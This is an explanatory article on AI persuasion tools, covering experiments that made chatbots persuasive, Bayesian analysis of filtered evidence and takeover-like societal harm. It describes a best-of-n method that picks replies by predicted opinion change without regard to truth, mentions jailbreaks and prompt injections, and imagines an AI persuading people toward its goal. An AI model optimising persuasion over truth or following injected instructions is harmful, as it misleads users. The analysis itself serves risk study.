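# AI persuasion tools that can argue for any conclusion, and the risk to human discussion

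## What persuasion tools are and how their effect is measured

A persuasion tool is a system that helps its user move a chosen audience toward a chosen conclusion. The computer engineer Wei Dai described an extreme version, in which the user enters any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and the system returns the most convincing arguments for it. He feared that once such systems existed, nobody could join a discussion, online or offline, without risking their "object-level values being hijacked". Object-level values are the particular things a person cares about, such as animal welfare or national independence, as distinct from their views on how to settle such questions.

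Wei Dai's description opens *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo did the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. He asked whether persuasion tools could do harm comparable to an AI takeover without an AI that has goals of its own, and he labeled the whole post speculation.

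The LessWrong version has the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", while the copy on the center's own site, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, has "takeoff" in place of "AGI". These terms recur throughout the debate:

- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do.
- Agency is the capacity of a system to pursue goals of its own by planning and acting.
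- Takeoff is a rapid rise of AI capabilities far beyond human level.
- An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, and no longer people, determine what happens in the world, and people cannot win that control back.

In the system Wei Dai described, the user supplies the goal, and the system only has to find words that persuade the audience. It therefore needs neither agency nor an AI takeoff.

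### Six types of tool

Kokotajlo's list is broader than Wei Dai's description. It includes anything that might make a person or an AI system more likely to accept what someone wants them to.

| Type | What it does | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | Tests messages on samples of people and uses the results to write and target new ones | In routine use by advertisers and campaigns, as it was in 2020 |
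| Feeder | Chooses which news, posts or search results a person sees | In routine use on large platforms |
| Chatbot | Talks with the target and argues for the conclusion | Exists |
| Coach | Reads the conversation and advises the user on what to say next | Exists; a general-purpose chatbot can do it on request |
| Drug | Makes the target more suggestible | Speculative |
| "Imperius Curse" | Gives an AI system an input that makes it agree to a request or change sides | Exists in weak forms |

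The chatbot was largely a forecast when Kokotajlo wrote. The language model GPT-3 had just appeared, and he thought chatbots "might become actually good". He pointed to Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first built at Microsoft, as the kind of system someone could retrain to promote a government or an ideology. He later added a real example of the coach, a New York Times tool that advised readers on how to persuade hesitant people to get vaccinated. His only support for the drugs was rumors about scopolamine and the observation that alcohol lowers inhibitions.

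The last type takes its name from a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter books. Kokotajlo presumed it would not work on people. But an attacker can steal a copy of an AI system and try millions of inputs on it until one succeeds, which nobody can do with a person. The weak forms in 2026 are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its developer's rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that an AI assistant then follows.

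Wei Dai's fear is about tools that produce arguments, namely chatbots, coaches, and analyzers when they guide the writing. Most experimental work in recent years has studied the same tools. A feeder can also shift opinions, but only by choosing among messages that other people wrote.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's mind through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting the reasoning of the persuadee, the person whose opinion the persuader tries to change.

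*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses a broader definition, under which an AI system persuades whenever it changes what its users believe, whether or not anyone intended the change. One example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned in 2022 to check whether the company's language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. After long conversations with the model, he concluded that it was sentient, which Google had not wanted. With a persuasion tool, by contrast, somebody chose the conclusion beforehand, so one can ask who chose it and whether the listener knows.

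It is easy to see that an invented quotation or a false deadline is manipulative, and that a valid proof, set out in full for someone who can follow it, is not. Presenting selected facts falls between these extremes, and it is much harder to tell whether it is manipulative.

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its main street to cars, and there are twenty true and relevant facts, ten on each side. A persuasion tool used to argue for closure gives a resident the seven facts in its favor that most sway people like her. She checks that all seven are true and, reasoning correctly from them, concludes that the street should close. This could be described as persuasion without manipulation, because she reached the conclusion through her own reasoning, but the tool could also be said to have exploited her reasoning's reliance on treating the facts she hears as a fair sample of all the facts.

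Whether the seven sentences manipulate the resident depends largely on what she knows about the chatbot, so nobody can tell just by reading them. People accept this kind of selection from a lawyer in court because they know what a lawyer's job is and will hear from the other side. If the resident knows that the chatbot works for the closure campaign, she can discount what it says and look for the other ten facts. She has no reason to do either if she thinks it is a neutral assistant.

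Fact-checking is least able to police persuasion tools when they mislead by leaving things out, because a fact-checker can rate each claim a tool makes but has nothing to rate where it omitted something. Kokotajlo guessed in 2020 that selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news, but he offered no data for that.

### How a language model becomes a persuader

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to hold a conversation. Making the resulting model persuasive can take very little extra work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, used three methods to do this with 19 models and showed what each method requires.

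The easiest persuasion tool to make is a prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. It gives the stance to argue for and may add a strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight such prompts. In the simplest, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, tell stories, argue from the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), or draw out the listener's experiences before arguing (deep canvassing). Anyone who can type instructions to a chatbot can use such a prompt, unless the developer has trained the model to refuse.

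Post-training is any training that shapes a language model's behavior after it has learned from bulk text. To make a model more persuasive, developers can collect conversations in which people changed their minds and train the model to imitate the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters or to a developer's service for adjusting them, and outsiders have neither for many commercial models.

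A reward model avoids that obstacle. It is a model trained to score candidate replies, here by how much they are likely to change the listener's opinion. The researchers trained theirs on 56,283 conversations in which they had recorded the change. It then worked alongside the persuader as follows:

1. The listener writes a message.
2. The persuader generates at least 12 different replies to it.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far together with each candidate and predicts the resulting change of opinion.
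4. The system sends the candidate with the highest prediction and discards the rest.

The system sends the candidate *r*ᵢ with the largest predicted change *f*(*h*, *r*ᵢ), where *h* is the conversation so far and *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the candidates. The method does not change the persuader, so it also works on a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain.

Nothing in *f* represents truth, so a false claim and a true one with the same predicted effect on the listener get the same score. The method also depends on a large set of conversations in which the opinion change was recorded. Kokotajlo roughly anticipated this when he wrote that cheap measurement of people's ideology would let developers use it as a training target.

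A developer can personalize any of these methods by giving the persuader information about the listener, so that it can adapt its arguments to that person.

### How researchers measure the effect

In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations" on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The treated group talks with a model instructed to argue for a fixed stance on the issue, and the control group has no such conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again.

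Random assignment allows researchers to test whether the conversation caused a change. With enough participants, the two groups will be nearly alike in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to ask about. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference.

The control group matters because people's answers change even without persuasion. Some participants reconsider when they see the question again, some hear news in between, and some click in a slightly different place. Suppose the treated group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 40 to 42. The treated group rose 12 points, but 2 of those would have come without persuasion. The effect is therefore 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one step on the scale.

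That does not mean that 10 percent of people were converted. The figure is an average shift, and very different patterns produce it. Measured against the control group:

- every participant might have moved up by 10 points
- one in five might have moved up by 50 points and the others not at all
- six in ten might have moved up by 20 points and two in ten down by 10, with the rest unchanged.

If everyone would have ended at 42 without the conversation, the first pattern puts them all at 52, just past the midpoint, so everyone changes sides after moving only 10 points. In the second, four fifths stay at 42 and the rest move to 92. In the third, some people move away from the position being argued for. The average effect doesn't show how many people changed sides, so researchers have to count them separately. The starting point also limits the effect, since someone who begins at 95 can move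 only 5 points higher. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore report some effects both for all participants and for those who disagreed at the start.

An estimate from a sample also depends partly on chance, and researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average effect. For two groups of *n* people each, whose answers have a standard deviation *s* (a measure of how widely the answers spread), the interval extends about 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*) to either side of the estimate. With a standard deviation of 25 points and 1,000 people in each group, the interval for the 10 pp effect is about 7.8 to 12.2 pp. With 100 people in each group, it is about 3.1 to 16.9 pp, which is too wide for researchers to tell a modest effect from a very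 large one.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for who signed up. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were UK adults who take part in online studies for pay, not a representative sample. However, weighting the results to match the population by age, sex and education barely changed them. Pay also keeps people in a conversation they might never have started at home. Participants had to stay for two exchanges to be paid, and they stayed for seven on average.

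Percentages cause further confusion because authors also use them to compare one effect with another. When the same researchers write that prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27 percent, they mean that the average effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 pp, a gain of 2.3 pp. Reading the 27 percent as a 27 pp shift in opinion would overstate that gain more than tenfold.

A 0 to 100 scale measures opinions, which the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues distinguished from attitudes in 1953. An opinion is the answer a person usually gives to a specific question, while an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Burtell and Woodside, who use this distinction, think attitudes are closer to what people actually do and are where the most dangerous effects of persuasion arise. Participants also mark the scale minutes after the conversation ends, when the arguments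 are fresh, so a researcher who wants to know whether a change lasts has to question the same people again later. Hackenburg and colleagues did so once, a month after the first of their three experiments.

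## Why a convincing argument may be weak evidence

A convincing argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion when equally convincing arguments for false claims are common. Persuasion tools make such arguments more common because people can use them to get a polished case for either side of almost any question. The same argument can therefore be weaker evidence than it was before these tools were available.

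### The value of an argument under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(*E* | true) / P(*E* | false)

Here *E* is the evidence, and P(*E* | true) and P(*E* | false) are the probabilities of getting it if the claim is true and if it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

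In an invented example, a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so her odds are 1 to 1. Without persuasion tools, people can make a convincing case for 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so a convincing case should raise her belief from 50 to 75 percent. Persuasion tools then raise the two rates to 90 and 80 percent. The ratio falls to 90/80, or about 1.1, and a convincing case should raise her belief only to about 53 percent.

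| | True claims with a convincing case | False claims with a convincing case | Belief after a convincing case | Belief after an unconvincing case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| With tools | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

An unconvincing case is still twice as likely when the claim is false, so it counts against the claim as much as it did before. But the tools have cut the share of cases that are unconvincing from 60 percent to 15 percent. If the listener reasons correctly, most conversations now leave her about as confident in the claim as she was before.

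If she doesn't know about the tools, she will keep raising her belief to 75 percent whenever she hears a convincing case. Her average belief across many claims then rises from 50 to about 69 percent, although only half of the claims are true. Suppose instead she knows that half of the cases she hears come from tools, but not which half. She would then hear a convincing case for 75 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones, so a convincing case should raise her belief only to 60 percent, even if the person making it argued honestly and without a tool.

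The listener in this example considers only whether a case convinced her. She can do better if she can check the argument itself, because nobody can produce a valid proof of a false theorem. A convincing argument is weakest as evidence on questions where checking is difficult, such as moral and political ones. It takes experiments to find out how well real listeners tell true claims from false ones.

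### Filtered evidence

Filtered evidence is evidence, often true, that someone selected because it supports the conclusion they want others to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 LessWrong post *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates the problem with a biased coin. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. A speaker flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

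Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker decided what to report:

- If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads, or about 89 percent.
- If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails. The odds are then 1 to 16, or about 6 percent.
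- If the speaker would have reported those flips only when more than 98 percent sure that the coin favors heads, the listener can be equally sure.

Yudkowsky applied this to a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but allows him to leave things out. He might mention that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If there are enough signs to choose from, a listener who simply adds up the ones he mentions will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

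Suppose a resident with no initial view hears seven true facts in favor of closing the main street to cars. If each fact doubles her odds, she goes from even odds to 128 to 1 for closure. If she had heard all twenty facts, ten on each side and all equally strong, they would have canceled out.

In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky described how a careful listener's belief should change during such a speech. It should rise with each new sign, partly because the arguer might have had none left to give. It should drop sharply when he says "therefore" and stops, because the listener then knows no more signs are coming. Another commenter pointed out that the opening points are informative too, because people usually start with their best ones, and Yudkowsky agreed.

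Both clues depend on the speaker running out of material. A language model can keep producing points for as long as the conversation lasts, and its operator can decide when it stops. The listener therefore learns much less from the length of the case than she would if a person were arguing.

Filtering can turn a supporting fact into evidence against the conclusion. In the second coin example, three genuine heads leave the listener fairly sure that the coin favors tails. *Biased information as anti-information*, an essay on the "backfire effect", treats arguments as data points from which a listener estimates an average. A point below her current estimate normally lowers it, but can raise it once she allows for the points that someone has withheld. People who grow more confident in their own view after hearing the other side's arguments may therefore be reasoning correctly, if they expected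 a stronger case.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, and Yudkowsky warned against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a subject well has probably already heard the best points on her own side, so she has no reason to imagine undiscovered ones that would cancel out a new fact such as the blue stamp, which is still evidence. He thought filtered arguments were most dangerous to a person who hears about a question for the first time and from one side only.

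Courts deal with filtering by hearing two opposed sides, each with a motive to present what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thought this worked almost as well as having one curious investigator when a question has only two possible answers, but less well when it has many sides. Kokotajlo considered a similar hope, that the correct side would tend to win if everyone had persuasion tools. He thought this possible but not probable, because two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to have had that effect.

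### What a skeptical listener can infer from silence

Under some conditions, a listener can correct for the filtering. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more he sells. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them.

Suppose a laboratory has graded the product from 1 to 5 and the buyer knows that the salesman has the certificate. A salesman with a 5 will show it. If the buyer is shown nothing, she can infer that the grade is 4 or lower, so a salesman with a 4 will show his certificate too, to avoid being taken for someone with a worse one. The same reasoning then applies to a 3 and a 2, until only a salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, a strategy Milgrom called "extreme skepticism," and the salesman's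 best response is to disclose everything.

This requires that communication costs nothing and that the salesman cannot lie, for example because a product demonstration would expose him or because the law requires truth in advertising. The buyer must also know what he wants her to do and be able to detect when he is withholding something. If she isn't sure that a laboratory ever tested the product, the chain of inferences fails, since a salesman without a certificate may have nothing to hide.

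These conditions seldom hold when someone talks to a persuasion chatbot. The chatbot may invent facts or appear to be a neutral assistant. Even if the resident knows that it works for the closure campaign, she probably doesn't know that there are twenty relevant facts, so she can't notice that thirteen are missing. If she did know, and counted every missing fact against closure, the campaign would do best to have the chatbot give her the three remaining facts in its favor. She could then work out that the other ten were against closure.

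### Persuading a judge who reasons perfectly

A persuader may gain even when the listener knows exactly how the evidence came about. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

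The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to question, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. If he finds out nothing, the judge always acquits, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If his investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

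1. All 30 guilty defendants get an incriminating result.
2. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 get an incriminating result and 40 get a result that clears them.
3. Half of the 60 defendants with incriminating results are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50 percent for each of them and convicts.
4. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them.

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants although she knows that 70 percent are innocent. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and he has not lied to her. When the probability of guilt is exactly 50 percent, she has no preference between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor wants. He could remove the need for this assumption by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.

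Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to her starting belief, and here they do, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 percent. Within that limit, the prosecutor gets her to the threshold for conviction as often as possible. In the remaining cases she becomes certain of innocence, which does him no harm because she would have acquitted anyway. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

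The prosecutor cannot make the judge more confident, on average, that innocent defendants are guilty. Her average belief in their guilt falls from 30 to about 21 percent, because she ends up at 50 percent for three sevenths of them and at zero for the rest. A listener like her moves toward the truth on average, even when an advocate has designed the evidence. If a chatbot reliably moves people toward false claims, those people must differ from her, most likely by not knowing how it chose its evidence or not allowing for that.

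The model assumes that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor has chosen, and that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow gave several real settings where this is roughly true. In the United States, for example, prosecutors have to disclose important evidence that favors the accused, and companies have to submit the design of a drug trial to the regulator in advance. The model still gives the same outcome if the prosecutor is allowed to conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation was run and can verify whatever the prosecutor does report.

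The user of a persuasion tool normally makes no such commitment. He can generate a thousand cases in private and show the listener the best one. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a persuader without commitment can never do better than one with it, so no form of communication could get this judge to convict more than 60 percent of the time. But this limit applies only if the listener reasons perfectly and understands the situation. If the prosecutor secretly repeats a faulty test until it incriminates the defendant, and the judge believes he ran it once, the prosecutor could get a conviction every time.

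The model is also difficult to apply outside such examples. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggested using it to think about persuasive AI. One participant replied that the calculation requires defining the set of possible states of the world, which would be practically impossible in most cases.

### Refusing to be moved by arguments

A listener who cannot work out how someone chose the evidence can decide not to let arguments change her mind. Scott Alexander (2013) described how he came to do this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds.

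He got past this by reading other writers of the same kind, who gave incompatible explanations of Noah's Flood. They couldn't all be right, yet each seemed to have practically proved his theory. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed. He justified this with Bayes' rule, arguing that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should keep the belief he started with.

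Alexander limits his own refusal mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people with little education are right to go further and reject any belief that sounds "weird", since otherwise politicians, swindlers and smooth-talking partners could argue them into anything.

The LessWrong user Benquo suggested that most people may already live in the world that Wei Dai feared. For them, taking arguments at face value would be "not a capacity-enhancing tool, but a security vulnerability". They would ignore the argument and judge whether the speaker seems friendly by signs of group membership that are hard to fake. Kokotajlo, who opened his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk with this comment, agreed that people have lived in such a world to some extent for millennia. Neither offered data showing that people behave this way.

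A listener who refuses to be persuaded by arguments also turns away good ones. In the invented example, suppose that she accepts a claim when she hears a convincing case for it and rejects it otherwise. Without persuasion tools, she accepts 60 percent of the true claims and rejects 80 percent of the false ones, so she is right 70 percent of the time. With the tools, she is right only 55 percent of the time. If she ignores arguments and guesses, she is right half the time. Ignoring arguments therefore lowers her accuracy by 20 percentage points without the tools but by only 5 with them, so it becomes a more reasonable choice as the tools spread.

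That calculation leaves out the effect on society when many people refuse. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work, so the same defense protects belief in astrology there. He accepts that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or follow cranks, but he thinks only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

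Medicine offers a partial way around this problem. Doctors tend to ignore exciting new results until other researchers have repeated the studies and specialist bodies have reviewed them. Individual doctors then don't have to judge every argument themselves, and good arguments can still gain acceptance, although slowly. This approach depends on the specialist bodies being harder to mislead than individual doctors.

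### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the reasons they are given, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Part of his argument is that if listening to others had usually harmed people, they would have evolved to stop listening. He also argues that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns have mostly failed to change minds, and have worked best when they told people what they already wanted to hear.

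Mercier's thesis implies that the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is well above 1 for ordinary listeners, because false claims are less likely to convince them than true ones. The opinion shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured count against a strong version of the thesis, but they do not show that people are gullible, since a careful listener should also shift on hearing good reasons for the first time. Evidence that people shift as far toward false claims as toward true ones would count much more strongly against the thesis.

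Mercier's historical evidence also comes largely from mass messages, which reach everyone in the same form and cannot be adapted to answer objections. He thinks arguments work best in discussion, where people can respond to each other's doubts. A chatbot can answer the doubts of millions of people at once, so the failures of past propaganda are a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots will be.

Persuasion tools weaken several of the checks Mercier describes. A tool can select true facts that don't conflict with anything the listener believes, and a reward model can pick the reasons she is likely to find most convincing. She cannot judge the motives of a speaker whose employer is hidden. Someone caught lying from an anonymous account can open another one, so his reputation is less at risk than that of someone who lies to people he will meet again. Mercier's case is a good reason to doubt that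 a tool could make anyone believe anything, but it is less reassuring about a gradual fall in the likelihood ratio, which would do harm even if people remained fairly hard to fool.

### Two defenses for the long run

Kokotajlo wrote that defenses against persuasion tools would improve, and Wei Dai asked which ones he had in mind. Wei Dai could think of only two that would work in the long run, though he said he might not be imaginative enough.

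The first is to build AI systems that can tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones and filter out the latter, for people and for themselves. He thought this would require solving "meta-philosophy", the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. An imperfect filter could still help. Suppose that, in the invented example, it blocks half of the convincing cases for false claims and a tenth of those for true ones. Convincing cases would then get through for 40 percent of false claims, down from 80, and 81 percent of true ones, down from 90. A convincing case that gets through should raise the listener's belief from 50 to 67 percent, compared with 53 percent without the filter.

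The filter is hardest to build for the moral conclusions that worried Wei Dai most. A system can check a calculation or a quotation against something independent of the argument, but people disagree about what would show that a moral argument is correct. If developers trained the filter on human ratings of arguments, it could learn to approve whatever persuades the raters. Attackers would also have a strong incentive to search for inputs that get past it.

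The second defense is to retreat into an information bubble with trusted people and AI systems, and block communication from everyone else. This resembles Alexander's decision to rely on archaeologists, but it covers every subject. The people inside would miss outsiders' good arguments and struggle to discover mistakes they all shared. They would also have to choose whom to trust before closing the bubble, possibly based on arguments a persuasion tool had written.

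Kokotajlo replied that he mostly agreed about the long run but saw nearer obstacles to overcome first. He was optimistic that technology could help people reason together in ways no one had thought of yet. He said debate between AI systems might work, though he wasn't confident it would, and that Wikipedia and the searchable record of conversations on the internet already helped. He thought the balance had recently been shifting in a negative direction but might shift back.

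## Whether persuasion tools could cause takeover-like harm without agency

Kokotajlo thought the balance between persuasion tools and defenses could tip toward the tools before anyone built AGI, and much of his 2020 post is about what that would do to a society. Nothing in his argument depends on a chatbot deciding to seize power. People use the tools for causes they already believe in, and the harm comes from many of them doing so at once. The argument has five steps:

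1. Persuasion does not need general intelligence. Most types of persuasion tool already existed in weak form in 2020, and developers could keep improving them without AGI.
2. Data and fast feedback favor the persuader. Propagandists used to find out slowly and roughly whether a message had worked, while a company that runs a chatbot can find out from millions of conversations and adjust the next one.
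3. Followers of an ideology use the tools on outsiders, to win converts, and on each other, to keep rival ideas out.
4. Access is unequal. A large movement has more money and data, and its tools get better with use, so it pulls further ahead. Fewer ideologies remain, and each is stronger and less likely to split.
5. A society dominated by such ideologies gets worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks from advanced AI.

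"Ideology" here covers religions, political movements and any other set of ideas that people hold and pass on together.

The first step is easy to accept in 2026, since Hackenburg and colleagues made persuasive chatbots from ordinary language models, in some cases with only a prompt. The second step rests partly on Kokotajlo's guess that some strategies work only in one exact version for one kind of person, and that no human persuader has enough conversations to find that version. He imagined a tool that flusters people with a question about machine consciousness, changes the subject, and a week later gets half of them to go along with an argument for machine rights, compared with 10 percent normally. These numbers are invented, and a developer could learn such a trick only by following the same people for a week, so the feedback would be much slower than the second step assumes.

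Step four is the weakest. Anyone can write a persuasive prompt, so access to that kind of tool is fairly equal. Unequal access is more plausible for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of recorded conversations, or for a news feed that reaches a hundred million people. Kokotajlo accepted that the balance of power might not change if every movement had equally good tools.

The history of earlier media doesn't settle the question. Kokotajlo mentioned suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. A reader replied that people seemed to misuse new media most at the start, while a few groups controlled them, and that debate became more truthful as more people joined in. Kokotajlo answered that science, business and sports betting seem to move toward the truth overall, but religion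 and politics don't. Unlike bettors, who lose money when they are wrong, voters may never find out that they were.

He hedged nearly all of this. In the post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he wrote that he expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve too, leaving people somewhat worse at reasoning together. He had not ruled out more extreme outcomes, but he did not expect AI propaganda to drive the world insane. He saw a 5 percent chance that this problem matters more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

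Even a modest decline mattered to him because he dates an AI takeover from the day it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may come well before any AI system is in control. If worse public debate delays agreement on what to do about AI, that day comes sooner.

### How a 10 percent advantage adds up

Kokotajlo wrote that a tool which made a group's ideas replicate at a 10 percent higher rate would be "a big deal". He gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why he might be right. Suppose 1 percent of people hold a view. In each round of people passing on their views, the number who hold it grows by a factor 10 percent larger than the number who hold rival views. If *p*₀ is the share at the start, the share after *n* rounds is

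*p*ₙ = *p*₀ × 1.1ⁿ / (*p*₀ × 1.1ⁿ + 1 − *p*₀)

The odds of holding the view start at 1 to 99 and rise by 10 percent each round. After 20 rounds the odds have grown 6.7-fold, and about 6 percent hold the view. After 50 rounds the odds have grown 117-fold, and 54 percent hold it. Most of the increase in the share comes late, so the advantage could look harmless for a long time.

The result depends heavily on the advantage lasting and on everyone being open to the view:

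| Assumption | Share after 20 rounds | Share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage stays at 10 percent | 6% | 54% |
| Rivals get an equally good tool after round 20 | 6% | 6% |
| Only a fifth of people would ever consider the view | 5% | 17% |
| The advantage halves every ten rounds as people get used to the tool | 4% | 6% |

In the second row, the movement remains six times its original size even after its rivals catch up. A temporary lead can therefore matter even if everybody ends up with the same tool.

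The table doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Fifty rounds take less than a year if people pass on a view every week, but more than a thousand years if parents pass it on to their children. The calculation also equates spreading an idea with winning someone over. Many people share a post without believing it, so a tool that gets a group's posts shared 10 percent more often may increase the number of people who hold the group's view by far less than 10 percent.

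### Keeping members instead of winning them

A movement can also grow by losing fewer people. Suppose that each year 2 percent of outsiders join it and 8 percent of members leave. Its share of the population settles at 20 percent, where the numbers joining and leaving are equal. If a persuasion tool doubles the rate of joining, the share rises to 33 percent. A tool that halves the rate of leaving has the same effect on the share, but the average member then stays for 25 years instead of 12.5.

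Sam Clarke, commenting on the post on LessWrong, thought this second effect could do harm even if the number of ideologies never fell, because each could get more "sticky", meaning harder to leave. For example, two movements might each have half the population, with 8 percent of each side switching every year. If both use persuasion tools on their own members and switching falls to 2 percent, polls would show no change in support. But people would then keep the same view for 50 years on average, so society would take much longer to respond when one side turns out to be wrong.

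Clarke expected stickier ideologies to make debate harder and leave fewer sources that people on all sides trust. He compared this to the Covid pandemic, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they did not trust public health advice. More speculatively, he mentioned value lock-in, in which a society can no longer correct its values, even if they are mistaken. Kokotajlo said stickiness was a good point and that he might have been wrong to emphasize the number of ideologies.

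### People who persuade themselves

In the comments, Kokotajlo described how a tool without goals might still direct human action. He began with an AI that does have a goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and persuades people to pursue it. The soldiers, engineers and managers would all be human, and it would look as though one group of people was conquering the rest. He thought it would still be fair to call this an AI takeover, because the people would be carrying out the AI's plan.

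He then changed the scenario so that the tool has no agency. It only produces persuasive messages, and people do all of the planning. As a joke, some people program the tool to make its audience want paperclips, and try it on themselves. It works, and because they now want paperclips, they decide to keep using the tool and improve it so that they never stop wanting them. They recruit others and set out to conquer the world.

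Kokotajlo called this version "super unrealistic". He thought a milder one was likely, in which people use persuasion tools to become more faithful to their existing beliefs or more radical in them. For example, a religious believer might ask a chatbot to answer her every doubt, and an activist might ask for daily reasons to stay committed. He thought even an effect of a few percentage points would matter to society. Since everyone is wrong about something, he expected such tools to strengthen mistaken beliefs along with correct ones.

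People have always done some of this by attending sermons or reading newspapers that agree with them. A chatbot can go further by answering a particular doubt as soon as it arises, before the person raises it with a friend who might share it. The danger also depends on repeated use. A believer who stops after a month may return to her old level of confidence, but if the tool also strengthens her wish to keep using it, as in the paperclip story, the change can sustain itself.

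### Whether "takeover" is the right word

Clarke objected to the word "takeover" in the title of Kokotajlo's post. He thought the effects Kokotajlo described made persuasion tools an existential risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe for humanity's whole future more likely without being one itself, or possibly a way for some people to gain power over others. He could imagine a takeover by a narrow AI that had goals, but not by one without goals, since it would have no reason to seek control.

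Kokotajlo replied that the title "was a mistake in retrospect". He no longer remembered why he had chosen it, but it might have referred to an earlier post in which he argued that the point of no return is what matters, and that a takeover is only its most prominent example. He still thought that if an ideology ran the world and had secured its position with AI tools, this could be called an unusual kind of takeover, though he did not care much about the terminology.

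In the milder self-use scenario, people remain in control. They choose the belief, make the plans and carry them out, so this is not an AI takeover in the usual sense. The outcome could still be as permanent as a takeover if the believers never wanted to change course and nobody else could make them.

Calling the harm a "takeover" affects where people look for a remedy. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* treats an attempted takeover as a choice that is rational from the AI's perspective and has some realistic chance of success. On that account, one can prevent a takeover by changing what the AI wants or what it can do. A persuasion tool has no goals to change, so the remedies have to concern the people who use it, the company that supplies it and the audience.

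### Which values spread most easily

Another commenter did not think the problem was really about AI. Some values are easier to spread than others in any given society, and the commenter called these "attractive". Persuasion tools might change which values are attractive, but so do many other inventions. The commenter made several further points:

- The most attractive values after a new technology arrives are probably close to those that were attractive just before. They would already be common, so people would not suddenly adopt something bizarre.
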